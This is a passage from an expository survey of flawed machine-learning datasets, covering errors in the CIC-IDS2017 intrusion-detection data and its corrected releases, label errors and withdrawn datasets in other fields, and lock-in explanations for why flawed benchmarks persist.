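Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, read CICFlowMeter's source code and inspected the traffic by hand. They found that the program closed a flow at the first FIN, although a connection stays open until both sides have sent one. The leftover packets, usually just an acknowledgement and the second FIN, then became a separate flow with the same label as the original. These fragments, which Engelen and colleagues call "TCP appendices", made up 25.9% of the dataset and about half of some attack classes. Rejoining the fragments to their connections cut the class for guessing file-server passwords from 7,934 flows to 3,984. CICFlowMeter also ignored RST packets, so it kept some flows open after their connections had ended.

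The labels were unreliable because they depended on which machines were communicating and when, not on what they sent. If an attacker's program opened a connection to a victim and sent nothing, the flow was still labelled an attack. Infected machines tried to connect to the botnet's controller, which rejected two out of three attempts, and these failed connections were still labelled "bot". Engelen and colleagues relabelled such flows as "attempted". The class of password-guessing attacks on a website shrank from 1,507 flows to 151.

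Relabelling cannot fix one of the faults that Engelen and colleagues found. The largest attack class, with about 230,000 flows, comes from a denial-of-service tool called Hulk, which is meant to make a server hold connections open for about two minutes. The version in CIC-IDS2017 instead sent requests to close each connection. They concluded that the attack was ineffective and that nobody could use the class as intended. Their corrected release still contains 158,469 of these flows, because only a new recording could supply a working attack.

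The recordings had faults too. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances it makes* (Lanvin, Gimenez and colleagues, 2022) reports duplicated packets, packets in the wrong order and attacks without a label. The order matters because CICFlowMeter uses it to decide which machine started a conversation. If the server's SYN-ACK appears in the file before the laptop's SYN, the program swaps source and destination, and an attack may be labelled as normal.

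Pekar and Jozsa (2024), in *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity*, found around half a million duplicate packets in each day's recording, or roughly 4% to 6% of the total. Thursday's traffic also included a port scan, in which an attacker tries many ports to see which are open. The scan produced about 64,000 flows, which neither the original dataset nor the release by Engelen and colleagues labelled as attacks. If a detector had correctly flagged these flows, they would have been counted as false alarms.

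In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) extended the checks to CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and reported many more errors in both datasets, from how the attacks were carried out to the documentation. In their view, the errors cast doubt on the findings of many publications.

The first of these checks took four years to appear. Engelen and colleagues say that researchers had largely assumed the dataset was correct and treated good classification results as confirmation. This reasoning is circular, because a classifier can score well by learning the dataset's errors.

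### What correction did to the scores

Engelen and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees, on three-quarters of the flows and tested it on the rest. They did this for the original data, a version with the flow construction fixed, and a final version with the labels also fixed. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of a detector's alarms that are right) with recall (the share of attacks it finds). A perfect score is 1.

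| Class | Flows, original | Flows, final | F1, original | F1, flows fixed | F1, labels fixed too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Infiltration | 36 | 32 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| SQL injection | 21 | 12 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Port scan | 158,842 | 159,023 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
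| All traffic (weighted average) | – | – | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The average did not change because the classes that changed most make up less than 0.2% of the flows. Anyone who reported only overall accuracy would have missed these changes. Some of them also rest on very little data, since the final test set had only about seven cross-site scripting flows and three SQL injection flows.

The duplicates in KDD Cup 99 had mostly inflated scores, but here the corrections raised them. Higher scores don't prove that the corrected data is better, because moving failed attacks out of the attack classes removes confusing cases and would make the task easier even if the new labels were wrong. The features the classifier relied on are better evidence. In the original data, it recognised bots partly by their RST packets, so it had learned to spot failed connections. In the final data, the absence of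 RST packets became an important sign of a bot, which may be the same shortcut in reverse. The clearest improvement was on a slow denial-of-service attack that sends its requests in intermittent pieces. The classifier began to use the gaps between packets, as a human analyst would, though its score barely changed.

Pekar and Jozsa could not reproduce the large gains that Engelen and colleagues and Lanvin and colleagues had reported. They trained random forests on five versions of the data, and accuracy was above 98% on every version and every day with attacks. The biggest gap was in Tuesday's traffic, where the forest found 77% of the attacks in the original data and more than 99% in each of the other versions. When they repeated the test with 15 selected features, it found more than 99% in the original as well. They suggest that differences in how the teams trained their models may explain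 the disagreement. They also warn that a classifier can do well on badly measured flows, because it can learn errors that follow a pattern as easily as real behaviour.

So the errors have little effect on claims about overall accuracy on this dataset. They matter much more for claims about particular attacks, and for the claim that a high score means the detector has learned what attacks look like, which is what most people want to find out from a benchmark.

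### Corrections of the corrections

Other researchers soon issued corrected releases, and at least six versions of the 2017 data now exist.

| Version | Issued by | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity | The original |
| WTMC-2021 | Engelen and colleagues | Rebuilt flows; failed attacks marked "attempted" |
| CRiSIS-2022 | Lanvin and colleagues | Duplicate packets removed; Thursday's port scan labelled |
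| Improved CIC-IDS2017 | Liu and colleagues | Flows and labels recreated, with the labelling code |
| NFS-2023-nTE | Pekar and Jozsa | Rebuilt with another program, NFStream; flows end only at a time limit |
| NFS-2023-TE | Pekar and Jozsa | As above, but flows also end at the first FIN or RST |

Pekar and Jozsa use the labels WTMC-2021 and CRiSIS-2022 to keep the versions apart, but a paper that says only "corrected CIC-IDS2017" could mean any of several. The successor also has variants, such as NF-CSE-CIC-IDS2018-v3 in the University of Queensland's *NetFlow v3 Datasets*, which its makers re-extracted from the original packets. Even papers that use the unmodified 2017 release may not share a common test. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) compared the number of flows per class in such papers and found that no two matched, because researchers had merged some classes and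 reduced or dropped others.

The researchers who corrected the datasets also disagree about what a correct flow is. Engelen and colleagues followed the written standard for TCP, the protocol that governs these connections, under which one FIN does not close a connection. Pekar and Jozsa reply that commercial monitoring tools usually do end a flow at the first FIN or RST, so the "corrected" flows differ from those a detector would receive in practice. They also found that the repaired CICFlowMeter kept updating flows after marking them as finished, which left some with more than 100 FIN or RST flags. Both definitions are reasonable, since the standard describes the connection itself while commercial practice determines what data a working detector receives. A benchmark maker has to choose one and document the choice.

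The corrected releases also needed fixing. In August 2023 Lanvin (posting on GitHub as mlanvin, 2023) reported in *Fixes for labelling scripts* that the scripts for labelling the corrected data deleted every row with an empty value before assigning labels. A port scan often sends a single packet, which leaves no gap between packets to measure, so the deletion had removed almost half of the port-scan flows. Lanvin proposed replacing the empty values with −1. Lisa Liu-Thorrold and Engelen preferred 0, because negative numbers can cause problems in neural networks. Engelen had also changed CICFlowMeter to correct the direction of reversed flows. Lanvin objected that some attackers deliberately open with a SYN-ACK, so the program would now reverse flows that had been correct. The discussion stopped that September with the proposal still open.

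Rebuilding the corrected data takes several steps that users of the makers' ready-made table can skip. In *CNS2022 Code* (2022), Liu and colleagues tell users to download the raw packets, delete a stray file that contains the previous day's traffic, run two programs that repair and reorder the packets, run the modified CICFlowMeter, and then run a labelling script. Two of the scripts have "original_version" in their names and deliberately reproduce the old faults for an experiment.

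Some researchers do use the corrected data. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026), a study of whether detectors recognise unfamiliar attacks, uses the release by Liu and colleagues. Zaro first removed rows with missing or infinite values, the kind of step that had caused the labelling scripts to lose port scans. From the remaining 2,099,971 flows, Zaro removed another 384,774 that were exact duplicates or had the same values as a flow with a different label. Only 7,695 distinct port-scan flows were left. Some of this loss is natural, because probes in a scan look alike, but it means two careful users of the same corrected release can end up with very different data.

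One paper cannot show how common this choice is. Zaro calls CIC-IDS2017 one of the most used benchmarks in the field, and that name covers both the original and its repaired versions. Someone counting the papers that cite the dataset would therefore learn little about which version people use without also reading how each paper prepared its data.

Catalogue users may not learn that there is a choice to make. The reading list in Fraunhofer FKIE's COMIDDS entry *cic ids2017* includes the papers about the errors, but the entry's description of the dataset contains no warning. The entry *cse cic ids2018* does mention artefacts that make detection artificially easy.

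### Why 89 datasets did not settle the matter

Researchers could also have switched to an entirely different dataset. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025), in *Network Intrusion Datasets*, surveyed 89 public datasets released up to 2023 and downloaded each one to check it. They doubt that a shortage of datasets, the usual excuse for using KDD Cup 99, is still the main problem. They think suitable datasets exist but researchers are largely unaware of them, partly because there is no standard place to look.

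Lack of awareness cannot be the whole explanation. The users of KDD Cup 99 who cited its critics knew about the flaws, and many must have known about NSL-KDD. Researchers who look for a replacement will also find similar faults in the well-known alternatives. For the poster *Pillars of Sand* (2022), Engelen, Flood and colleagues examined five widely used datasets by hand, including both Canadian ones. Of the 67 attack classes, 41 had a problem affecting most of their flows and another 16 had one affecting some. The most common problem was repetitive attack traffic, which makes the attacks too easy to recognise. In almost every class, a neural network needed no more than 200 examples to pass 95% accuracy. For the "worms" class of the UNSW-NB15 dataset, it passed 99% with fewer than 50.

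Shared tools spread errors from one dataset to the next. *A Novel Approach to Network Traffic Analysis* (2025) calls CICFlowMeter one of the most widely used programs for producing flow data, and researchers outside the Canadian institute have built datasets with it. The same paper reports that Rosay and colleagues found duplicated features, miscalculated values and wrongly identified protocols in CICFlowMeter's output. Engelen and colleagues confirmed that the TCP appendices were also present in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, so researchers who switched to it from the first Canadian dataset did not avoid them.

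Even a newer dataset without these faults would face the deeper objection that no public dataset can represent all networks. Goldschmidt and Chudá point out that every network has its own users, layout and service provider, so the same attack can look different on two networks. Normal activity also varies. A large file transfer at three in the morning might be a routine backup at a hospital but a theft at a small law firm. Removing private data from real traffic makes it less useful, and artificial traffic tends to be too simple. They cite an estimate that public datasets cover only 33% of known attacks. A benchmark also has to stay fixed for comparisons to be fair, while networks and attacks keep changing.

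Test results support this objection. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues, 2026), a survey of recent methods, reports that detectors perform substantially worse when tested on a different dataset from their training data, or on later traffic, and that many studies still run neither test. If no single dataset can represent all networks, a detector's score on one dataset is evidence about the network it came from, and a broader claim needs results from several datasets.

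The objection does not excuse the errors in CIC-IDS2017, however. Goldschmidt and Chudá separate limits inherent to networks from those that dataset makers can avoid, such as poor documentation and processing mistakes. Closing a connection too early and labelling an empty one as an attack are avoidable mistakes. Most of the makers in their survey discuss no limitations, and Goldschmidt and Chudá suspect that many never analyse their data thoroughly. Liu and colleagues recommend that makers publish their labelling code with every new dataset, so others can check the labels before building on them.

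## Flawed and withdrawn datasets in other fields of machine learning

Intrusion detection might be a special case. Network traffic is private, hard to label and different on every network, so researchers had an unusually good reason to use bad data. Photographs are much easier to collect. If flawed datasets also stay in use for years in fields where data is plentiful, scarcity is probably not the main cause.

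This section compares four kinds of defect in datasets from other fields: wrong labels, test items that are too easy, a variable that many people find objectionable, and pictures of people who never agreed to appear. Wrong labels and easy items make scores misleading, but an objectionable variable or a lack of consent usually doesn't, so datasets with only these last two problems aren't discredited in the sense used so far. They are still useful for comparison because in several cases their makers took the data offline.

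### Wrong labels

Northcutt and colleagues checked the test sets of ten datasets, including ImageNet, for wrong labels. They estimate that at least 3.3% of the labels are wrong on average, with rates from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% in QuickDraw, a set of 50 million doodles. The true rates are probably higher, because people only checked labels that an algorithm had flagged. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that nobody had noticed the scale of the problem because checking labels by hand is expensive. They published corrected test sets, but most researchers still use ImageNet's original labels.

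MMLU, the exam-style benchmark with many faulty virology questions, has a re-checked version called MMLU-Redux. The new version has not replaced the original, much as NSL-KDD did not replace KDD Cup 99. The 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues chose as representative of current practice include the original MMLU, MMLU-Redux and four other variants.

### Tests that one line of code can pass

A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as a pump's temperature recorded every minute. An anomaly detector has to flag the stretches where something has gone wrong. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (Wu and Keogh, 2020) examined the most popular benchmarks for this task, which came from Yahoo, the software company Numenta, NASA and a research lab. It found that most of the individual series had at least one of four flaws.

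The most striking flaw is that many of the problems are trivial. Wu and Keogh call a problem trivial if one line of MATLAB code can solve it using only basic operations, such as taking a mean or the difference between neighbouring values. For Yahoo's benchmark, they mostly needed variations on a single rule, which flags the measurement $x_t$ when

$$|x_t - x_{t-1}| > u\,m_t + c\,s_t + b.$$

The left side is the size of the jump from the previous measurement. On the right, $m_t$ and $s_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the jumps nearby, $u$ is either 0 or 1, and $c$ and $b$ are constants. The rule flags any jump that is much larger than its neighbours. A second version also uses the direction of the jump. Together, the two versions solved 316 of Yahoo's 367 series (86.1%). For 193 series the constant $b$ was enough, so the rule simply flagged any jump above a fixed size.

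The 86.1% is not a fair score for a detector, because Wu and Keogh used the labels to find the best constants for each series separately, while a working detector has to choose its settings in advance. But the result shows how obvious most of the anomalies are, and it makes a score of 90% from an elaborate neural network much less impressive. Wu and Keogh add that a method tested on this data may still be good, but the benchmark can't show that it is.

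The other three flaws resemble those of KDD Cup 99. In some of the NASA series, one long anomaly takes up more than half of the test data, although anomalies are supposed to be rare. Some labels are wrong. One Yahoo series contains two almost identical sudden drops, but only one is labeled as an anomaly, so a detector that flags both scores lower. The last flaw, run-to-failure bias, arises when engineers record a machine until it breaks. The anomaly then tends to come at the end, so a detector can score well by always flagging the end.

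Researchers noticed the criticism, but the old benchmarks stayed in use. The 2024 survey *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* lists the same four flaws and concludes that most of the popular datasets are unsuitable. *PaAno* (2026) still describes several commonly used benchmarks as structurally flawed. It tests its new detection method on TSB-AD, a 2024 benchmark with corrected labels, and drops point adjustment, a scoring convention that typically gives a detector credit for a whole anomalous stretch if it flags any point in it. Point adjustment can inflate scores even when the data is sound.

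Wu and Keogh released their own replacement, the UCR Time Series Anomaly Archive. They argue that a test series should ideally contain exactly one anomaly, because the detector then only has to locate it, which makes scoring simple. *PaAno*, citing the makers of TSB-AD, counts this one-anomaly restriction among the unrealistic assumptions of existing benchmarks. As with the corrected versions of CIC-IDS2017, the people repairing the data disagree about what a correct version should look like.

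### A column that encodes race

The Boston Housing data is a table of 506 districts around Boston, which the economists David Harrison and Daniel Rubinfeld used in a 1978 paper on the value of clean air. Machine-learning teachers later adopted it as an exercise in predicting house prices. One of its columns is

$$B = 1000\,(p - 0.63)^2,$$

where $p$ is the proportion of Black residents in the town. The formula assumes that prices fall as the Black population grows from zero and rise again once it passes 63%. It also hides the original figure. Towns that are 53% and 73% Black both get a value of 10, so nobody can tell them apart from this column.

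Someone comparing two prediction methods can simply delete the column, but it can't be relied on to show how race affected prices, because the answer is partly built into the formula. A student who leaves the column in trains a model that prices houses by the race of the neighbours, perhaps without realising it. Harrison and Rubinfeld had printed the formula in their paper, so anyone could have objected from the start, but the objections became prominent only about four decades later. In 2022 the popular Python library scikit-learn removed the table, which it had supplied with its software.

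### Withdrawn data that stayed in circulation

In 2016 Microsoft researchers released MS-Celeb-1M, a face recognition dataset of about 10 million photographs from the web. The photographs were supposedly of celebrities, though many of the people were not public figures. Undark's *Limits to Growth* (2021) gives the number of people as 100,000, while *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) gives it as about 10,000. DukeMTMC, also from 2016, contained video of people on Duke University's campus and was made for testing systems that track a person across cameras. In 2019 the researchers Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace and the *Financial Times* reported that the people in these datasets had not consented, and that companies tied to mass surveillance were using the data. The makers took both datasets down within months.

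Peng and colleagues then measured how much difference this made. They listed 54 datasets of faces and people and chose the two most cited of those that had been withdrawn, along with an older dataset that was still available. In December 2020 they collected papers citing each dataset or one of its known derivatives, and sampled about 20% of the papers for the two withdrawn datasets. One of the researchers read each sampled paper to see whether it used the data and in what form. The table gives the uses they found in papers published in 2020, the year after the withdrawals.

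| | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the sample, all years | 275 | 276 |
| Uses in 2020 | 73 | 54 |
| of the original dataset | 1 | 11 |
| of a derived dataset | 72 | 17 |
| of a model already trained on the data | 0 | 26 |

Scaled up to all the papers Peng and colleagues had collected, this comes to roughly 365 uses of DukeMTMC and 270 of MS-Celeb-1M in a single year. These figures are probably too low, because the researchers kept finding derivatives that were not on their list. In an earlier blog post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, they had found at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data and came out after the withdrawal, at least 116 of them through derived datasets.

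Nearly all the DukeMTMC uses involved DukeMTMC-ReID, which consists of pedestrians cropped from the original video. Researchers use it for re-identification, which means recognising the same person in pictures from different cameras, and did not turn to it to get around the withdrawal. Across all years, the sample contained 142 uses of DukeMTMC-ReID and only 14 of the original, so Duke had withdrawn the version that hardly anyone used. DukeMTMC-ReID remained available, although it contained the same people, who had not consented.

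MS-Celeb-1M spread in more ways. The original was still available on file-sharing sites, and 20 code repositories offered face-recognition models trained on it. Someone who downloads such a model may never see the photographs or learn where they came from. Researchers also made five "cleaned" versions of the dataset by removing wrongly labelled pictures. These corrected releases fixed the labels but did not address consent.

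The datasets' makers had also given researchers little reason to stop using them. The Duke team apologised in the student newspaper, but DukeMTMC's web page simply stopped working. Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over". Neither asked researchers to stop using the data. One student wrote on Reddit that their thesis had stalled because every paper on re-identification used DukeMTMC, and asked whether anyone had a copy.

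Some of the 2020 papers were probably under way or under review when the datasets were withdrawn. The counts show that use continued after withdrawal, but not whether withdrawal reduced it, because nobody knows how many more papers would have used the datasets otherwise.

The makers of Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures from the web, withdrew it after a 2020 critique of its offensive labels and lack of consent. They asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. But CIFAR-10, one of the most widely used image-recognition benchmarks, consists of pictures from Tiny Images and is still in use. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), for example, uses it and calls it "a standard public benchmark dataset" in reply to a checklist question about risky data. This seems fair, because the defect mostly did not carry over. CIFAR-10 has ten harmless categories,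 such as frogs and trucks, and paid students chose its pictures by hand. Whether a derived dataset shares its parent's defect depends on what its makers took from the parent, so a count of derived datasets can overstate the problem.

The cases compare as follows.

| Dataset | Main defect | Made public | Evidence of later use | Repair or replacement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Wrong labels | By 2021 | Most researchers still use the 2012 labels | Several corrected sets of labels | Original is still standard |
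| Yahoo and similar time-series data | Trivial items, wrong labels | 2020 | Still in common use in 2026 | UCR archive, TSB-AD | Some researchers have switched |
| Boston Housing | Column encoding race | In the original paper, 1978 | Unclear | Users can delete the column | scikit-learn removed it in 2022 |
| MS-Celeb-1M | No consent | 2019 | 54 uses in a 20% sample of 2020 papers | None that fixes consent | Withdrawn, but copies and trained models remain |
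| DukeMTMC | No consent | 2019 | 73 uses in a 20% sample of 2020 papers | None that fixes consent | Withdrawn, but derived data remains |
| Tiny Images | Offensive labels, no consent | 2020 | CIFAR-10 still standard in 2026 | None | Withdrawn, with a request to delete copies |

Intrusion detection is therefore not the only field that keeps using discredited datasets. ImageNet's users can download better labels for free, and most don't, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. The evidence is stronger for some datasets than for others, though. Peng and colleagues counted how often datasets were used, while the evidence on ImageNet and the time-series data comes from researchers' descriptions of their own fields.

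### Whether the rankings survive

It is reasonable to keep using ImageNet if wrong labels lower every classifier's score by about the same amount, because the better classifier still ranks higher. The best evidence that they may do so comes from two studies, one that rebuilt the test and one that corrected it.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 new pictures from the same photo-sharing site, uploaded at around the same time as the originals, and had crowd workers select them under the original instructions. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new pictures from Tiny Images, which was still available, and two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done for the original. They then tested about a decade's worth of classifiers on the old and new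 pictures.

Every classifier did worse on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But their order hardly changed. On ImageNet, a straight line predicts the new accuracy from the old one very well:

$$\text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2.$$

A classifier that scored 80% on the old test therefore gets about 68.6% on the new one, and a classifier that scored 70% gets about 57.5%. Both lose more than 11 points, but the better classifier's lead grows slightly, from 10 points to about 11.

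To find the cause of the drop, Recht and colleagues split it into three parts. Let $L_S$ be a classifier's error rate on the old test and $L_{S'}$ its error rate on the new one. Let $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ be the error rates it would have on an endless supply of pictures like the old ones and like the new ones. Then

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'}).$$

The first bracket is the effect of tuning classifiers to the old test over many years, the second is the effect of the new pictures being harder, and the third is luck in drawing the new sample. With 10,000 pictures, luck moves a score by about one point, which is too little to matter. The better classifiers, which were mostly newer, lost less than the others. If tuning were the main cause, the newest classifiers should have lost the most, because their designers had the longest history of results on the old test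 to learn from. That leaves harder pictures as the main cause. Recht and colleagues could restore the old ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of the candidate pictures.

This is good evidence that a decade of heavy use did not spoil ImageNet's rankings. We can learn much less from it about flaws in how people built the dataset, because Recht and colleagues deliberately copied the original procedure. Any fault in that procedure probably affects the new test too, and two tests with the same fault can easily rank models the same way.

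Northcutt and colleagues removed ImageNet's label errors and found that the ranking of models barely changed. The same was true of 13 CIFAR-10 classifiers. They also removed correctly labelled pictures, so that the corrected ones made up a larger share of the test, and found that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 when that share reached around 9%. By their figures, ImageNet's test set has 1,428 pictures whose label they could correct and about 47,000 that were already labelled correctly, so reaching 9% means removing nearly 70% of the correctly labelled ones.

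The margin is comfortable, but less so than it looks, because the 1,428 pictures include only ones the algorithm had flagged. Northcutt and colleagues also had experts examine pictures it had not flagged, and the experts could correct the labels of 3.2% of them. Applying the experts' rates to the whole test set suggests that about 2,400 pictures have correctable labels, or between 5% and 6% of those with a clear label. This rough estimate, from a small sample, is still below 9%, but not by much.

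So the defence works for ImageNet when the classifiers' scores are far apart and the claim is only that one is better than another. It fails when scores are very close, so the general stability of the ranking doesn't support a paper that claims a record by a few tenths of a point. On the old test, the network PNASNet led NASNet by 82.9% to 82.5%. On the new pictures both score 72.2%, and PNASNet falls from first place to third while NASNet rises from fourth to first.

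A flawed dataset can also misrank systems when some gain more from the flaw than others. ImageNet has too few mislabelled pictures for this to change the ranking, but in KDD Cup 99, copies of one common record pushed a support vector machine to last place. Yahoo's time series may have a related problem. Wu and Keogh think that, because some labels are wrong, the 86.1% their rules achieve is probably about as close to perfect as anyone can get. If so, a detector that scores much higher may do so by matching incorrect labels.

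A stable ranking does not help someone who needs the score itself. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), the third dataset in the study by Peng and colleagues, tests whether two photographs show the same person. Before 2014, 3 of the 38 results on its website came from commercial systems, compared with 41 of 49 after 2016. In 2019 the site added a warning against using the test to conclude that a product is suitable for commercial use, partly because the dataset covers many demographic groups poorly. Peng and colleagues still found four companies advertising their scores, one of them 99.88%. Even if LFW ranked these products correctly, a buyer would not know how often any of them would fail on the people whose photographs it will compare.

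### How typical the survivors are

These datasets are all famous, which makes them a poor sample. Suppose critics report serious flaws in 100 datasets, and researchers abandon 95 within two years. The other five keep appearing in thousands of papers, as well as in surveys and further critiques. Someone who looks for examples of persistence 20 years later will easily find those five and may never hear of the 95. KDD Cup 99 shows that a discredited dataset can stay in use for decades, but not how often this happens.

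Researchers also look for flaws mainly in widely used datasets. Peng and colleagues, for instance, listed datasets with at least 100 citations each and chose the most cited of the withdrawn ones. This was sensible for a study of harm, but their figures probably overstate how much a typical withdrawn dataset is used.

Most datasets never become popular. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) counted how many papers used each dataset in Papers With Code, an online collection of benchmark results. In language processing, the top 10% of datasets were used by as many papers as the other 90%, so a dataset in the top group had on average nine times as many papers. In computer vision, the top 5% matched the other 95%, a ratio of 19 to one.

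*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) found that between 2015 and 2020, researchers working on the same task increasingly settled on fewer datasets. They also often borrowed datasets made for other tasks, and across the field they concentrated on datasets from a few elite institutions. A later summary with the same title (Koch, 2023) gives the size of the study as 43,140 papers.

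Most datasets probably have few users, so their flaws do little damage. But papers tend to use the same few popular datasets, and a single flaw in one of these can affect a large share of a field's results. Long-lived flawed datasets can therefore matter a great deal even if they are rare.

Akhtar and colleagues give the broadest view of flaws in current language-model benchmarks. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 model reports and similar documents that major developers published between 2022 and 2025. They kept the text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five of the documents and had usable leaderboards, then added some others to cover gaps. Forty of the final 60 had documented quality problems, such as contamination, wrong answers or ambiguous questions. So developers still report benchmarks that have published problems. But many of these problems are minor, and having one doesn't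 mean a benchmark has been discredited.

The benchmarks with documented problems were also older, averaging 51.5 months compared with 30.9 for the rest. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that makers may have become more careful, or that critics have had longer to examine the older benchmarks. The average of about four years is far short of KDD Cup 99's two decades, but the oldest benchmark in the study was only nine and a half years old, and the field is too young to have produced a 20-year-old language-model benchmark in common use.

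Their main result is about saturation, not length of use. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% are saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old, but the difference in this simple comparison is not statistically significant. Benchmarks with larger test sets saturate less. Keeping the test data private made no clear difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks had private test data.

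The headline figure of 29 highly saturated benchmarks also depends heavily on treating a test of $n$ items as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the five best models score between 98.2% and 99.2%. Treating the test as if it had about 22 items gives a standard error of 3.4 points for the gap and a saturation index of 0.92, which counts as very high. With all 500 items, the standard error is 0.7 points and the index falls to about 0.14, which counts as low. Akhtar and colleagues sort benchmarks into five saturation categories, and only 18% stayed in the same category when they used the full item count for every benchmark. The order from most to least saturated remained similar, so the study is a better guide to which benchmarks are more saturated than to how many are saturated.

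None of these studies can show how long a dataset usually stays in use after someone publishes a serious flaw in it. To find out, researchers would have to record such critiques as they appear and follow every criticised dataset from then on, including those that people quietly drop. Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022) note in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* that the end of a dataset's life has received far less attention than its creation and upkeep.

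## Why comparability and incentives keep a flawed dataset in use

Better labels for ImageNet were free to download, and so was a repaired version of KDD Cup 99, which most of that dataset's users ignored. Economists call a similar pattern in technology lock-in, where people keep using an inferior standard because each would be worse off switching alone.

### From typewriters to datasets

The standard example is the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, describes how the inventor Christopher Latham Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to stop the typebars from jamming. By the 1890s engineers had largely solved the jamming problem and some rival machines had a more sensible layout, but the industry still settled on QWERTY. David gives three reasons. Touch typists had memorised QWERTY, which made QWERTY machines worth more to offices. As offices bought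 more of these machines, more typists learned the layout, which made it cheaper for everyone to use. Finally, manufacturers could easily rearrange the keys, but typists could not easily retrain.

All three reasons have counterparts in benchmarking. A new score means little without other scores on the same data, so a dataset becomes more useful as more papers report scores on it. Researchers also build up code, know-how and published results that are tied to one dataset. *Exploring discrepancies in findings obtained with the KDD Cup '99 data set* (Engen, Vincent and Phalp, 2011) objects that critics of the data had largely ignored the value of the extensive research based on it.

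*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models this idea mathematically with two competing technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it. An online explanation, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, describes newcomers arriving one at a time in random order, with half naturally preferring each technology. If a run of people who prefer A happens to arrive, A improves until even those who naturally prefer B choose it, and so does every newcomer after that. The winner depends on who happened to arrive first and need not be the better technology.

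Other economists doubt that this happens often. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, point out that an early choice can persist without doing any harm, or can turn out badly in ways nobody could have foreseen. Neither is a market failure, which requires that people passed up a better option that was known and feasible. If moving everyone would cost more than it gained, staying put is the right decision. They also consider the evidence about QWERTY very weak. *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (David, 1999) was still answering that criticism years later.

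The test from the keyboard debate is useful here regardless of who is right about keyboards. Researchers who adopted KDD Cup 99 in 1999 made no mistake, because McHugh did not publish his critique of the data it was built from until late 2000. Those who kept using the original after 2009, when a version without the duplicates was available, are much better candidates for lock-in.

Lock-in is only one of several reasons researchers use a flawed dataset. In the mushroom photographs, every poisonous specimen sits on a laboratory bench. A researcher who has never heard about the benches will probably stop using the photographs once someone points out the flaw. Another knows about the benches but has no other photographs, so a new collection would help. Someone who only wants to measure how fast a program runs has no need to switch, and neither does someone who can show that the ranking of programs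 holds despite the flaw, as ImageNet's mostly does. A locked-in researcher knows about the benches, has better photographs and wants to know whether a program recognises poisonous mushrooms, but still tests on the old photographs because every rival's score is on them. This researcher would switch after seeing colleagues do so, but not in response to another critique or dataset.

### The argument and its premises

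The case for lock-in in benchmarking rests on three premises:

1. A result is worth more to its author when others can compare it with their own.
2. Moving to a new dataset takes work, because someone has to run the older methods on it to get baselines.
3. Careers reward publishable gains more than they reward sound data.

If all three hold, a researcher who switches alone does the extra work and loses the comparison, even if the whole field would be better off switching together.

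The first premise is plausible because shared tests have benefits. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) notes that a small set of widely used benchmarks reduces noise and aids comparison. In fields without such a set, such as recommender systems and reinforcement learning, researchers have more freedom to pick tests that suit their method, according to Dehghani, Tay and colleagues in *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021).

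But a fixed set of tests also favours some methods over others. In what Dehghani and colleagues call the benchmark lottery, a method may seem superior because it happens to suit the tasks its field has settled on. They used the scores of 55 language models on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks, to rank the models on every possible set of four tasks. The 70 sets gave six different winners and almost 60 different versions of the top three. On Long Range Arena, which tests models on long inputs, the model with the best overall score came first on none of the five tasks in their comparison.

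These experiments show that the choice of test matters even when no test is faulty. They also suggest that teams may stay with an old benchmark because switching is risky as well as laborious. A team whose method leads on the old benchmark might place fifth on a new one. A team with an unusual new method might gain from switching, but Dehghani and colleagues point out that such methods struggle at first against established, carefully tuned models.

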